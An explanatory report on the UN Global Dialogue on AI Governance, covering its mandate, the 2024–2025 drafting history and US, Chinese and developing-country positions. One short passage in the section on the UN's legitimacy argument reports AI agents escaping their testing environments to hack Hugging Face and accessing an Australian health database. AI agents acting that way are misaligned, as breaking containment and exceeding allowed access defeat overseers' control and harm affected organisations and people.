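# Can the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance produce real international coordination given U.S.–China rivalry?

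## What the Global Dialogue is and what would count as coordination

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created it in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. People disagree about whether it can get states to coordinate on AI, mainly because the two countries that lead the field are at odds over it. The United States rejects global governance of AI, while China calls the UN the main channel for it. The two also talk to each other directly, so sceptics doubt that a UN meeting adds much. Supporters answer that only a forum with universal membership can produce arrangements the rest of the world will accept. Beyond this rivalry, governments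 and companies disagree on the risks of AI, the safeguards it needs and who should set them, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

### What resolution 79/325 allows

The Dialogue's founding text is the UN General Assembly's four-page *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. It also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), 40 experts who present a yearly report at the Dialogue.

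In paragraph 4, the Assembly makes the Dialogue "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The discussions are meant to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets) and to narrow digital divides between and within countries. The paragraph does not give the Dialogue power to set rules, monitor anyone or settle disagreements.

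The range of subjects, by contrast, is very wide. The Assembly listed seven:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI
- interoperability, meaning arrangements that let different national rules work together without making them identical
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
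- open-source software, open data and open models

For Geneva the United Nations grouped these into four themes, which put safety and interoperability under one heading.

The preamble limits the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to the non-military domain. A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI and excludes civilian AI. In practice the two domains overlap, since a general-purpose model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. The Dialogue's mandate therefore excludes some of what worries Washington and Beijing most about each other's AI.

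The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, and always alongside another UN event. In 2026 this was the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good Global Summit, and in 2027 it will be a forum on science, technology and innovation for development. Each session must include a plenary with a segment for ministers and heads of government, the Scientific Panel's report, and the thematic discussions. The schedule is tight, since five minutes for each of the 163 countries that sent delegations to Geneva would have taken more than thirteen hours.

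Companies, academics and civil society groups take part alongside governments. Their presence matters because a small number of technology companies control most of the data, computing power and capabilities at the frontier (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). But access is uneven. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue only "partly open", with medium barriers for civil society.

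For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Geneva session. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, appointed on 16 October 2026, will co-chair the next one, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

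States do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, and it is not binding. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum" and presents this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing. That argument has some merit, since a government that objects to global rules can attend without having to fight over a text. But it can also leave without having accepted or refused anything.

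In paragraph 8, the Assembly goes a little further and asks the co-chairs of the 2027 session to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital policy in which member states committed to creating the Dialogue. A July 2025 draft had included a negotiated declaration at this point, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The consultations have a modest task, since governments could agree on which subjects come first without agreeing on what to do about any of them. Even that may be hard. The Geneva co-chairs wrote that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting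 the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The resolution doesn't provide for what happens if the consultations fail.

The Assembly also provided no new money from the regular UN budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN has to publish. The ITU, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and two offices under the Secretary-General share the secretariat. The published list of organisations that helped participants from developing countries attend the Geneva meeting has four names: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. This arrangement is enough to hold a meeting, but it would struggle to run a testing programme or track what 193 governments do between sessions.

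Only two sessions have a date and a place, one in Geneva in 2026 and the other in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The resolution makes the Dialogue annual, and the UN describes it as a recurring event. But under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue's terms of reference during the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027. Member states could therefore strengthen, change or drop the Dialogue a few months after its second session.

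### What a resolution, a declaration and a treaty oblige a state to do

A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to member states, since Article 10 of the United Nations Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost any matter but only make recommendations on it. The UN's own staff, however, must carry it out. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from UNITAR, the UN's training institute for diplomats, describes every resolution as a mandate for the Secretariat. The Secretary-General therefore had to help set up the Dialogue, but no government has to attend it or act on anything said there.

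The Assembly does have one power over its members that carries some force, which is its control of the budget. Under Article 17 of the Charter, it approves the UN budget and divides the cost among members, and under Article 19, a state that falls two full years behind on its payments can lose its vote. The Assembly did not use this power for the Dialogue, which runs on existing funds and donations, so the United States and other reluctant members face no new charge that they could refuse to pay.

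A declaration usually sets out aims or principles. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that governments often choose the word to signal that they are taking on no legal duty, and gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example. A non-binding text may still have "political or moral force", according to the Canadian Department of Justice's *Definitions*. A government that ignores it breaks no law but may damage its reputation.

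Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not on its title, and their intent can be difficult to establish afterwards. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty despite its name. Even an oral promise from one foreign minister to another can bind if both sides intended it to, so private talks between two powers could also produce binding commitments.

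A treaty, in the strict sense, is a written agreement under international law by which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties. It binds only those that join it. A state typically consents by ratifying the text or acceding to it later. Some treaties set out a general framework first and add specific duties later. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer preceded the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which regulates the substances that damage the layer. The General Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty, as it did with the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, but governments have to negotiate the text first, and resolution 79/325 does not start such a negotiation.

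### Five levels of coordination

A scale for judging the Dialogue is more useful if it measures coordination by what governments and companies do rather than by the legal status of their agreements. A treaty can require its parties only to consult each other, and regulators can adopt the same test or form without a treaty.

| Level | What happens | An AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Exchanging views | Governments explain their policies and hear those of others. | The thematic discussions in Geneva |
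| 2. Shared terms and evidence | Governments use the same definitions and work from the same findings. | The Scientific Panel's preliminary report, which the United Nations calls a common evidence base, if governments do in fact rely on it |
| 3. Common practices | Regulators or companies in several countries do the same thing in the same way. | A common test for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) with shared thresholds for disclosure, as Camelli and de Mooij propose |
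| 4. Reciprocal commitments | Each government promises something because another promises it too. | The incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, provided that each side undertakes to use it |
| 5. Commitments that are checked | Governments make such promises and can find out whether the others keep them. | A hypothetical deal to safety-test every model above a certain size, with inspectors who compare each side's declarations with its data-centre records |

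Rivalry starts to hinder coordination in the step from common practices (level 3) to reciprocal commitments (level 4). A common practice can hold because everyone who follows it benefits regardless of what competitors do. A developer that can send one incident form to ten countries saves a lot of paperwork, and would probably keep using the form even if a competitor stopped. A reciprocal commitment requires a government to give something up, or to tell a competitor something it would rather keep quiet, in the expectation that the competitor will do the same. If one side could cheat unnoticed, the other has a reason to cheat first. Verification, meaning any way for one state to check that another is keeping a commitment, weakens that reason, so it is worth treating as a separate level (level 5).

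States don't have to reach the levels in order. Washington and Beijing could open a direct line first and argue about wording later. But a promise to report "serious incidents" is of little use until both sides mean roughly the same thing by the phrase, so higher levels tend to involve some work at level 2.

On this scale, the Dialogue's mandate covers level 1, and level 2 if the 2027 consultations succeed. Its discussions of interoperability could contribute to level 3, although regulators and standards bodies would have to do most of that work elsewhere. Levels 4 and 5 are beyond the mandate, and the Dialogue could at most prepare for them or let governments announce agreements reached elsewhere. If "real" coordination means that some regulator or company acts differently as a result, it begins at level 3.

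Commitments also need not be between the United States and China. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, found that the statements in Geneva divided over human rights and offered little on AI's risks to peace and security. It identifies universal access to AI technology as the one recurring theme that could produce some commitments. A pledge by richer states to share computing power with poorer ones would be useful coordination and would not require Washington and Beijing to trust each other, though it would do little about the risks of frontier AI.

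### Why the United States and China matter most

Frontier AI depends on very large amounts of computing power, and American companies own most of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Counting by location instead of owner, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electric power, using Epoch AI's data on chip owners. On each of these measures, the American share is several times the Chinese share.

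The gap in models is much smaller. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30, double its 2024 count, according to figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index cited by The Next Web (2026). Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026, though any major release can change a lead that small. Limits are probably harder to agree on when the two countries are close in performance but far apart in computing power, because the United States can fear losing its advantage in chips and China can fear that a limit would make its disadvantage permanent.

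The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to the writer Dror Poleg's analysis of Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026. The database covers only selected models and does not measure everything a country can do with AI. American and Chinese companies also run more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite, and more than 150 countries have no such centres.

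Other states still have some leverage. They can decide how hospitals, schools and police forces on their own territory use AI. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, also makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But an agreement among the other 191 UN members on how to train frontier models safely would cover almost none of that training if the United States and China stayed out.

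## How the UN came to create the Dialogue

Both Washington and Beijing let the General Assembly create the Dialogue. This is a little surprising, because American officials had argued against new UN bodies for AI even before Donald Trump returned to office. The process took about five years, and the final text left out most of the stronger proposals.

### From *Our Common Agenda* to the Advisory Body

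In 2020, as governments struggled to cooperate on the COVID-19 pandemic, UN member states asked for ways to revive the organisation. Secretary-General António Guterres responded the next year with *Our Common Agenda*, a set of reform proposals that included the Global Digital Compact. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024), an article for the development news site Devex, says the Compact was originally meant to set principles for an open, free and secure digital future. AI was only one of the Compact's subjects.

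In the summer of 2023, Guterres suggested a much stronger body than the Dialogue, an agency that would monitor and verify that countries use AI peacefully. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. That October he set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of just under 40 experts, to study the options. He had first proposed such a group in a 2020 plan for digital cooperation, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025).

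The Advisory Body briefed member states on 25 March 2024. Lynch reviewed a copy of the presentation, which proposed:

- a scientific panel to report on AI every six months and give early warning of risks
- a high-level contact group to discuss AI governance once a year
- a technical forum outside the UN to harmonise standards
- a public-private partnership to share technology and skills with developing countries
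- a global fund with $10 billion to start
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The Secretary-General's advisers thought it premature to create an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they set the idea aside before governments had negotiated anything. It was the only idea that would have reached level 5 (commitments that are checked).

The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), kept most of the earlier proposals. It replaced the contact group with a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year, and added a framework for the data used in AI. It still advised against an international AI agency for the time being, but said governments might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious.

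### Two resolutions in 2024, one from each power

While the Advisory Body was working, the United States drafted a General Assembly resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored, including China. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution calls for AI that is safe and respects human rights, and for narrowing the technical divides between countries.

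China followed on 1 July with resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, on helping developing countries build up their own AI. It had more than 140 co-sponsors. The United States backed it, and the Assembly adopted it, again without a vote.

This mutual support is better evidence of shared language (level 2) than of any willingness to accept limits, although it is sometimes taken as a sign that the two can cooperate on AI at the UN. Neither resolution created an institution or required either country to give anything up, and both covered only civilian AI. Opposing a popular text would also have annoyed the many developing countries that both powers were courting.

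The Biden administration also had a defensive reason for its resolution. In a confidential paper for other governments, which Lynch saw in April 2024, American officials wrote that the text "should not be misconstrued as identifying gaps" that new UN agencies would fill. They called any new panels, funds or other mechanisms premature. They doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions and thought a new forum would duplicate existing ones such as the Internet Governance Forum. In their view, the UN's specialised agencies could deal with AI in their own fields, such as food security for the Food and Agriculture Organization.

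Some of those agencies agreed. Diplomats told Lynch that the ITU and UNESCO had complained that Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, was proposing work they already did. China took nearly the opposite position from the Americans. One of its diplomats called for a UN process that member states would run by consensus, which would also let China block anything it disliked.

### What survived in the Global Digital Compact

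Governments negotiated the Compact through the spring and summer of 2024 and adopted it on 22 September as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on reforming international cooperation. An April draft recognised the UN's "central role" in supporting AI governance, which the final version changed to an "important" role. The April draft also cut the proposed fund from $10 billion to $100 million, all of it voluntary. In the final version, governments only asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building.

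In January 2025 the technology envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Camelli and de Mooij describe as the central hub for digital policy across the UN, including AI.

Two of the Advisory Body's proposed forums, the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, survived as firm commitments. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* explains that governments left the terms for both to a later negotiation. The Compact did specify that the Dialogue would take place alongside existing UN meetings and include outside groups as well as governments. These terms probably made the Dialogue easier for the United States to accept, since it had objected mainly to duplication and new institutions.

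### How the drafts changed in 2025

In November 2024, the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the negotiation, according to Spain's Foreign Ministry (*Spain and Costa Rica will act as co facilitators*, 2025). Talks opened on 17 January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office, so the new administration inherited its predecessor's promise.

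Nobody seems to have seriously pursued binding rules. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the two ambassadors compiled in February from early consultations, already provided for "non-binding outputs". Governments argued instead over who would choose the scientists and whether to negotiate any text on AI governance at all, and every draft changed the answer to the second question.

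| Text | What governments would produce on AI governance | Other notable features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Nothing; the co-chairs would write a summary | A two-tier panel of 60 experts; first Dialogue in September 2025 |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt, prepared when the Dialogue met in New York | A "Plenary on AI" of member states; a committee to appoint the scientists |
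| Revision 2, 4 June | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact | No plenary or committee; support only from existing resources |
| Revision 3, 24 June | A separate General Assembly resolution before that review | More on capacity-building; open-source AI added as a subject |
| Revision 4, 17 July | A negotiated declaration that outside groups could also endorse | No special weight for governments' nominations to the Scientific Panel |
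| Adopted text, 26 August | Common understandings on priorities, reached through consultations | Weight for governments' nominations restored |

The zero draft drew criticism from several directions. The International Chamber of Commerce welcomed non-binding outcomes because they would keep the Dialogue from "becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text" (ICC, 2025). Civil society groups feared that governments would dominate. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), they also warned of "corporate capture" of the Scientific Panel and asked that its members keep disclosing their interests after appointment, which the final resolution requires.

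Revision 1, the most ambitious version, would have given member states a standing body on AI. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes this body, the Plenary on AI, as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. It would comment on the scientists' work, elect half of the committee that appointed them, and choose the date and place of the next Dialogue. Member states would also have negotiated a declaration every second year.

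Less than three weeks later, all of this was gone from Revision 2. The two ambassadors wrote in their covering letter that they had used edits from member states and "bridging proposals" of their own (United Nations, 2025). The drafts don't show which government asked for which change, so the best evidence is what delegations said afterwards.

The Group of 77, a coalition of 134 developing countries that negotiates together with China, had wanted more from the resolution. After the Assembly adopted it, Iran listed four of the group's priorities that the negotiators had "largely disregarded": a plenary of member states, a central role for governments in nominating the scientists, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for participants from developing countries. The plenary and the negotiated outcome match provisions that were dropped between Revisions 1 and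 2.

The United States opposed any negotiated outcome, and groups with very different aims shared some of that opposition. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a June commentary from Global Partners Digital, called Revision 2 a "clear regression" because it reduced the role of outside groups, but also urged the Dialogue to avoid outcomes that only states had negotiated. Businesses wanted to avoid arguments over wording, and digital rights groups did not want governments to write the conclusions alone. Blaming only Washington for weakening the Dialogue would therefore be too simple.

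Revision 2 did not satisfy the developing countries either. GPD reported that the Group of 77 and China refused to support it and asked for more help with national AI policies and laws. Revision 3 came a week after GPD's commentary, with a new paragraph on capacity-building, a reference to high-performance computing in developing countries, and the promise of a separate resolution on AI governance.

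On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors, sent out Revision 4 as the "final draft" under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The text evidently wasn't settled by then, because the negotiators changed it again. A reposted copy of the UN's document list in *AI governance cooperation* (2025) includes a fifth revision from the start of August.

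The paragraph on outcomes changed the most. The adopted text replaced the July draft's "negotiations to elaborate a declaration" with "consultations to agree on common understandings" and dropped the idea that companies and civil society could endorse the result. In it, the UN General Assembly again told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations for the Scientific Panel, and asked for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. This looks like a trade in which developing countries lost the declaration and gained some influence over who sits on the panel, though no delegation has described it that way. A few days after Revision 4, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which is hostile to much international AI governance. That may have hardened the American position, but the only evidence of a link is the timing.

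Outside groups had little chance to influence the negotiations directly. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, complained that the negotiators invited them only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. This matches the official calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, which lists two stakeholder sessions, in February and April.

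### The Assembly adopts the text

The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft, so it was not any one country's proposal, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. A Secretariat official estimated that some of the new activities would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year afterwards. The official could not yet estimate the cost of the meetings themselves, and Britain regretted the lack of an estimate.

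In the speeches that followed, transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), many governments expressed reservations. The European Union said it was "not entirely satisfied" and that the process had been "tougher than expected". Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a willingness to give up its priorities. Russia stressed that the resolution excludes military AI. China welcomed the new bodies and promoted its own proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Argentina, which had already dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, dissociated itself from the entire resolution.

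The American delegate thanked the two ambassadors for steering the text to consensus but objected to several parts of it. The United States dissociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals and to gender. It also disputed the remaining outcome clause, saying that the Dialogue did not need to agree on "areas of common understanding" and that trying to do so would make the discussion less open and frank. The clause stayed in, and the United States did not formally dissociate itself from it.

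### The launch and the choice of co-chairs

The zero draft had scheduled the first Dialogue for New York in September 2025, but the negotiation ran so long that the UN held a launch meeting instead, on 25 September, during the General Assembly's high-level week. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president, chaired it and compared AI to the printing press and the Industrial Revolution in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*. According to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*, governments and UN agencies said at the meeting what they expected from the first full session in 2026.

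The United States did not attend, having rejected global governance of AI in the Security Council the day before. American companies did attend, including Microsoft and Meta, two of the companies that own much of the world's AI computing power. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about closing capacity gaps between countries, while Meta called for public-private collaboration and encouraged governments to follow the American AI Action Plan.

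On 31 October, Baerbock appointed Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as the first co-chairs. Both represent small countries that do not compete at the frontier of AI, which probably made them easier for the larger powers to accept. By early February 2026, more than 40 countries had joined their first consultations, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

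### Did the resolution pass because the Dialogue is weak?

The Dialogue probably won consensus because it has too little power for anyone to bother blocking it. CSIS takes a similar view and calls the text a "minimum common denominator". The drafting history mostly supports this. Later drafts dropped both the standing plenary and the negotiated declaration, and the United States accepted the text although it disliked even the mildest outcome clause. It probably would not have accepted Revision 1.

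But the Dialogue's weakness alone can't explain the result. Revision 2 had the weakest follow-up of the later drafts, yet it was the one the Group of 77 and China refused. They agreed after negotiators added more on capacity-building and, in the final text, on nominations. So a Dialogue with little power may have been necessary to keep the United States on board, but developing countries also needed the resolution to offer them something.

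The General Assembly also didn't need American consent, because it can adopt a resolution like this one by majority vote. The Group of 77 has more than two-thirds of the seats, so its members could have outvoted the United States and created the plenary they wanted. The concessions were needed only to avoid a vote. A likely reason for making them is that the resolution isn't binding, so outvoting the country with most of the computing power would have achieved little.

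The United States does not seem to have let the AI resolution through just to avoid being seen standing alone. Shortly afterwards, at the same meeting, the American delegation demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. It could have demanded a vote on AI too, but instead it put its objections on the record, which suggests that it saw the Dialogue as tolerable, or at least not worth forcing a vote over.

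The promise in the Compact also mattered. All the governments that joined the Pact for the Future in 2024 had committed to creating both bodies, so in 2025 they were arguing about how to design them, not whether to create them. Argentina's consistent refusal fits this explanation. But an earlier promise can't have been decisive for Washington, which used the same speech to reject the Sustainable Development Goals it had endorsed a decade before.

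American tolerance of the Scientific Panel did not last. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, as Newsday reported. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The panel had gained no new powers since August, so its limited powers had not been enough to keep American support for even six months. The consultations on common understandings, due around the second Dialogue in 2027, start from a worse position because the United States objected to them from the beginning.

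## The case for coordinating AI through the UN

The UN's leaders, most developing countries and China all want the UN at the centre of AI governance and use many of the same phrases in their speeches, but their aims differ. UN officials want rules that every country can accept as fair. Developing countries mostly want computing power and skills, while China wants to stop the United States and its allies from setting the rules without it.

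### The UN leadership's argument from legitimacy

UN officials begin their case with the fact that AI can do harm far from the company that built it. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Most countries have even less influence than Australia, which can pass laws for its own territory but has little say over how an American company contains its agents.

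António Guterres called for a global governance system when he opened the Geneva session. He warned against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future, a term for having an AI write software without checking the result closely. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In September he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Governments are paying attention to AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Debate, up from five statements four years earlier.

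Supporters rely on legitimacy to argue that the UN in particular should make the rules, since the points above don't show this. Camelli and de Mooij concede that the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, can move faster on technical standards. But they argue that rules set by clubs or markets will reflect the interests of the few who build AI. They think only the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that develop it and the people it affects. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, makes a softer claim. He accepts that other initiatives will exist and wants them to complement one another, with the UN as "the inclusive home for AI governance" (quoted in China Daily, 2026).

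The case for coordinating through the UN is practical as well as moral. If the G7 wrote a safety test for AI models, Brazil or Indonesia might see it as a trade barrier and write a different one. They would find it harder to reject a test they had helped design. Fewer incompatible rules would lower companies' costs and leave fewer loopholes.

I would not lean too hard on universality, however.

The UN includes every government but not everyone affected by AI, and many of its members silence critics at home. Outside groups can speak at the Dialogue, but Camelli and de Mooij complain that earlier UN dialogues gave too much room to people who build technology and too little to people who live with it. They also warn that small states may end up negotiating with companies as well as governments.

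### Why developing countries put capacity first

Developing countries have a more specific complaint. They live with the consequences of AI but rarely help decide how others build or govern it. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries, about three in five UN members, are outside existing international initiatives on AI governance. The figure comes from the UN Advisory Body's 2024 report and covers only initiatives that span several regions, so a country in a regional scheme could still count as excluded. It is also out of date, since every member state now has a seat at the Dialogue, but it shows how few governments took part in the early rule-making.

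A seat alone would not satisfy developing countries. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first. The ranking covers governments of all kinds, but it fits what developing countries asked for in the 2025 negotiations.

This is partly because many of these governments see AI mainly as a way to improve public services and catch up economically, according to *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026). They can't do much of that without hardware. Moses Jeres, a Zambian diplomat, said at a UN briefing in July 2026 that African countries have ambition and talent but lack computing infrastructure, good data and comparable standards. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said that countries need the data, models and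 technical support to adapt AI themselves, as well as access to finished products. China's UN mission organised the briefing, and Zambia and Pakistan had just joined a Chinese-led organisation, so the diplomats' praise there for Beijing's offers should be discounted somewhat. Their account of what they lack is easier to believe, because few countries have large AI data centres.

Capacity also affects how much say a country has over safety. A government without engineers or computing power can't test a frontier model, so it has to trust the developer or another government's regulator. It would struggle to enforce even a common safety standard it had voted for. The Scientific Panel's preliminary report supports this by tracing the AI divide to both unequal access to the technology and unequal capacity to influence its development.

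Capacity-building could crowd out everything else. Training courses and shared computers are popular and uncontroversial, whereas limits on frontier AI would require the two largest powers to give something up. A Dialogue that follows its members' ranking of priorities could produce useful aid but do very little about an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

### The Global AI Governance Roadmap

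The most detailed plan for turning the Dialogue into something stronger is Camelli and de Mooij's Global AI Governance Roadmap, which the Center on International Cooperation published in January 2026 with Norwegian funding. The roadmap proposes a single framework for governments to negotiate, with six annexes under three pillars.

| Pillar | Output | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing risks | Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework | Common tests, risk categories and thresholds for disclosure |
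| Managing risks | Declaration on AI and Information Integrity | Marking of synthetic media, duties for platforms and states during elections, human responsibility for decisions |
| Distributing rewards | AI Infrastructure Access Framework | Regional hubs, shared computing power, multilingual datasets and a voluntary fund |
| Distributing rewards | Responsible Public-Sector AI Guidelines | Minimum standards for how governments buy, audit and oversee AI, including systems from contractors |
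| Aligning rules | Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism | Minimum documentation and templates for recognising each other's rules |
| Aligning rules | Institutional Coherence Options Paper | A map of existing bodies and three models for coordinating them |

The work would take 24 months. In the first six, governments would consult, map existing initiatives and endorse the list of annexes. Over the following year, the Scientific Panel would supply technical briefs for a series of roundtables, and the co-chairs would write an interim report. Governments would negotiate a text in the last six months and then submit it to the General Assembly.

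Putting all this in one package would give developing countries a reason to care about tests for frontier models, because the same agreement would give them access to computing power. Companies would get more consistent paperwork. Most of the annexes are meant to produce shared terms and common practices (levels 2 and 3), and none includes reciprocal limits on frontier models for Washington and Beijing.

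But Camelli and de Mooij's plan doesn't fit the Dialogue's mandate well. They want a frank first session without negotiations, yet their process ends in a negotiated text, which resolution 79/325 does not provide for. The General Assembly would probably have to give the Dialogue a new mandate first.

The timetable is also tight. Even if the 24 months began when the plan came out, they would end in January 2028, four months after the review at which member states may decide the Dialogue's future. It is also unclear whether the result would be binding. Camelli and de Mooij describe the annexes as frameworks without binding obligations, but want the declaration on information integrity to set "enforceable expectations" for platforms and states. A non-binding text could do that only if national parliaments turned it into law.

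Supporters of UN coordination point to climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness as fields that advanced once governments combined scattered efforts into one framework. These precedents are less encouraging than they seem because the United States has left the Paris climate agreement, voted against the migration compact and stayed out of the pandemic agreement. If it also rejected a UN framework for AI, American companies could still adopt the common tests voluntarily, but nothing would oblige them to.

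### China and the "main channel"

Chinese officials repeatedly backed the UN's role in AI governance throughout 2026. In May, Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called for the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue to produce "practical outcomes" and said AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy" (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). At the July briefing, he called the UN "the main channel and the main platform for global governance on AI". The Foreign Ministry reaffirmed this position on 28 September, when a reporter asked whether China's new direct talks with Washington meant a change of policy and a spokesman answered that China would use both channels, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

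Beijing's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, also told the Dialogue that digital sovereignty gives countries the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (Xinhua, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026). By contrast, a White House adviser said at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that Washington wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards. Jia's position has clear appeal for governments that both powers are courting, and a country that wants American chips, Chinese models and European privacy rules has good reason to prefer it.

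China's other argument is for equal access. At the Security Council in December 2024, Fu opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and said a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the most likely target. Fu presented the issue as fairness to developing countries in particular, although China would gain a great deal if those restrictions ended.

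China has backed this policy with some practical work. Together with Zambia, it chairs a Group of Friends at the UN that promotes AI capacity-building. In its first two years, the group held four open meetings and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states. In August 2026, China and the UN also co-hosted a conference in Xi'an on AI and human development, which the Foreign Ministry cited as proof of China's support for the UN (People's Daily, 2026, *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development*). These activities are small in scale, with the workshops training about one person per UN member state on average.

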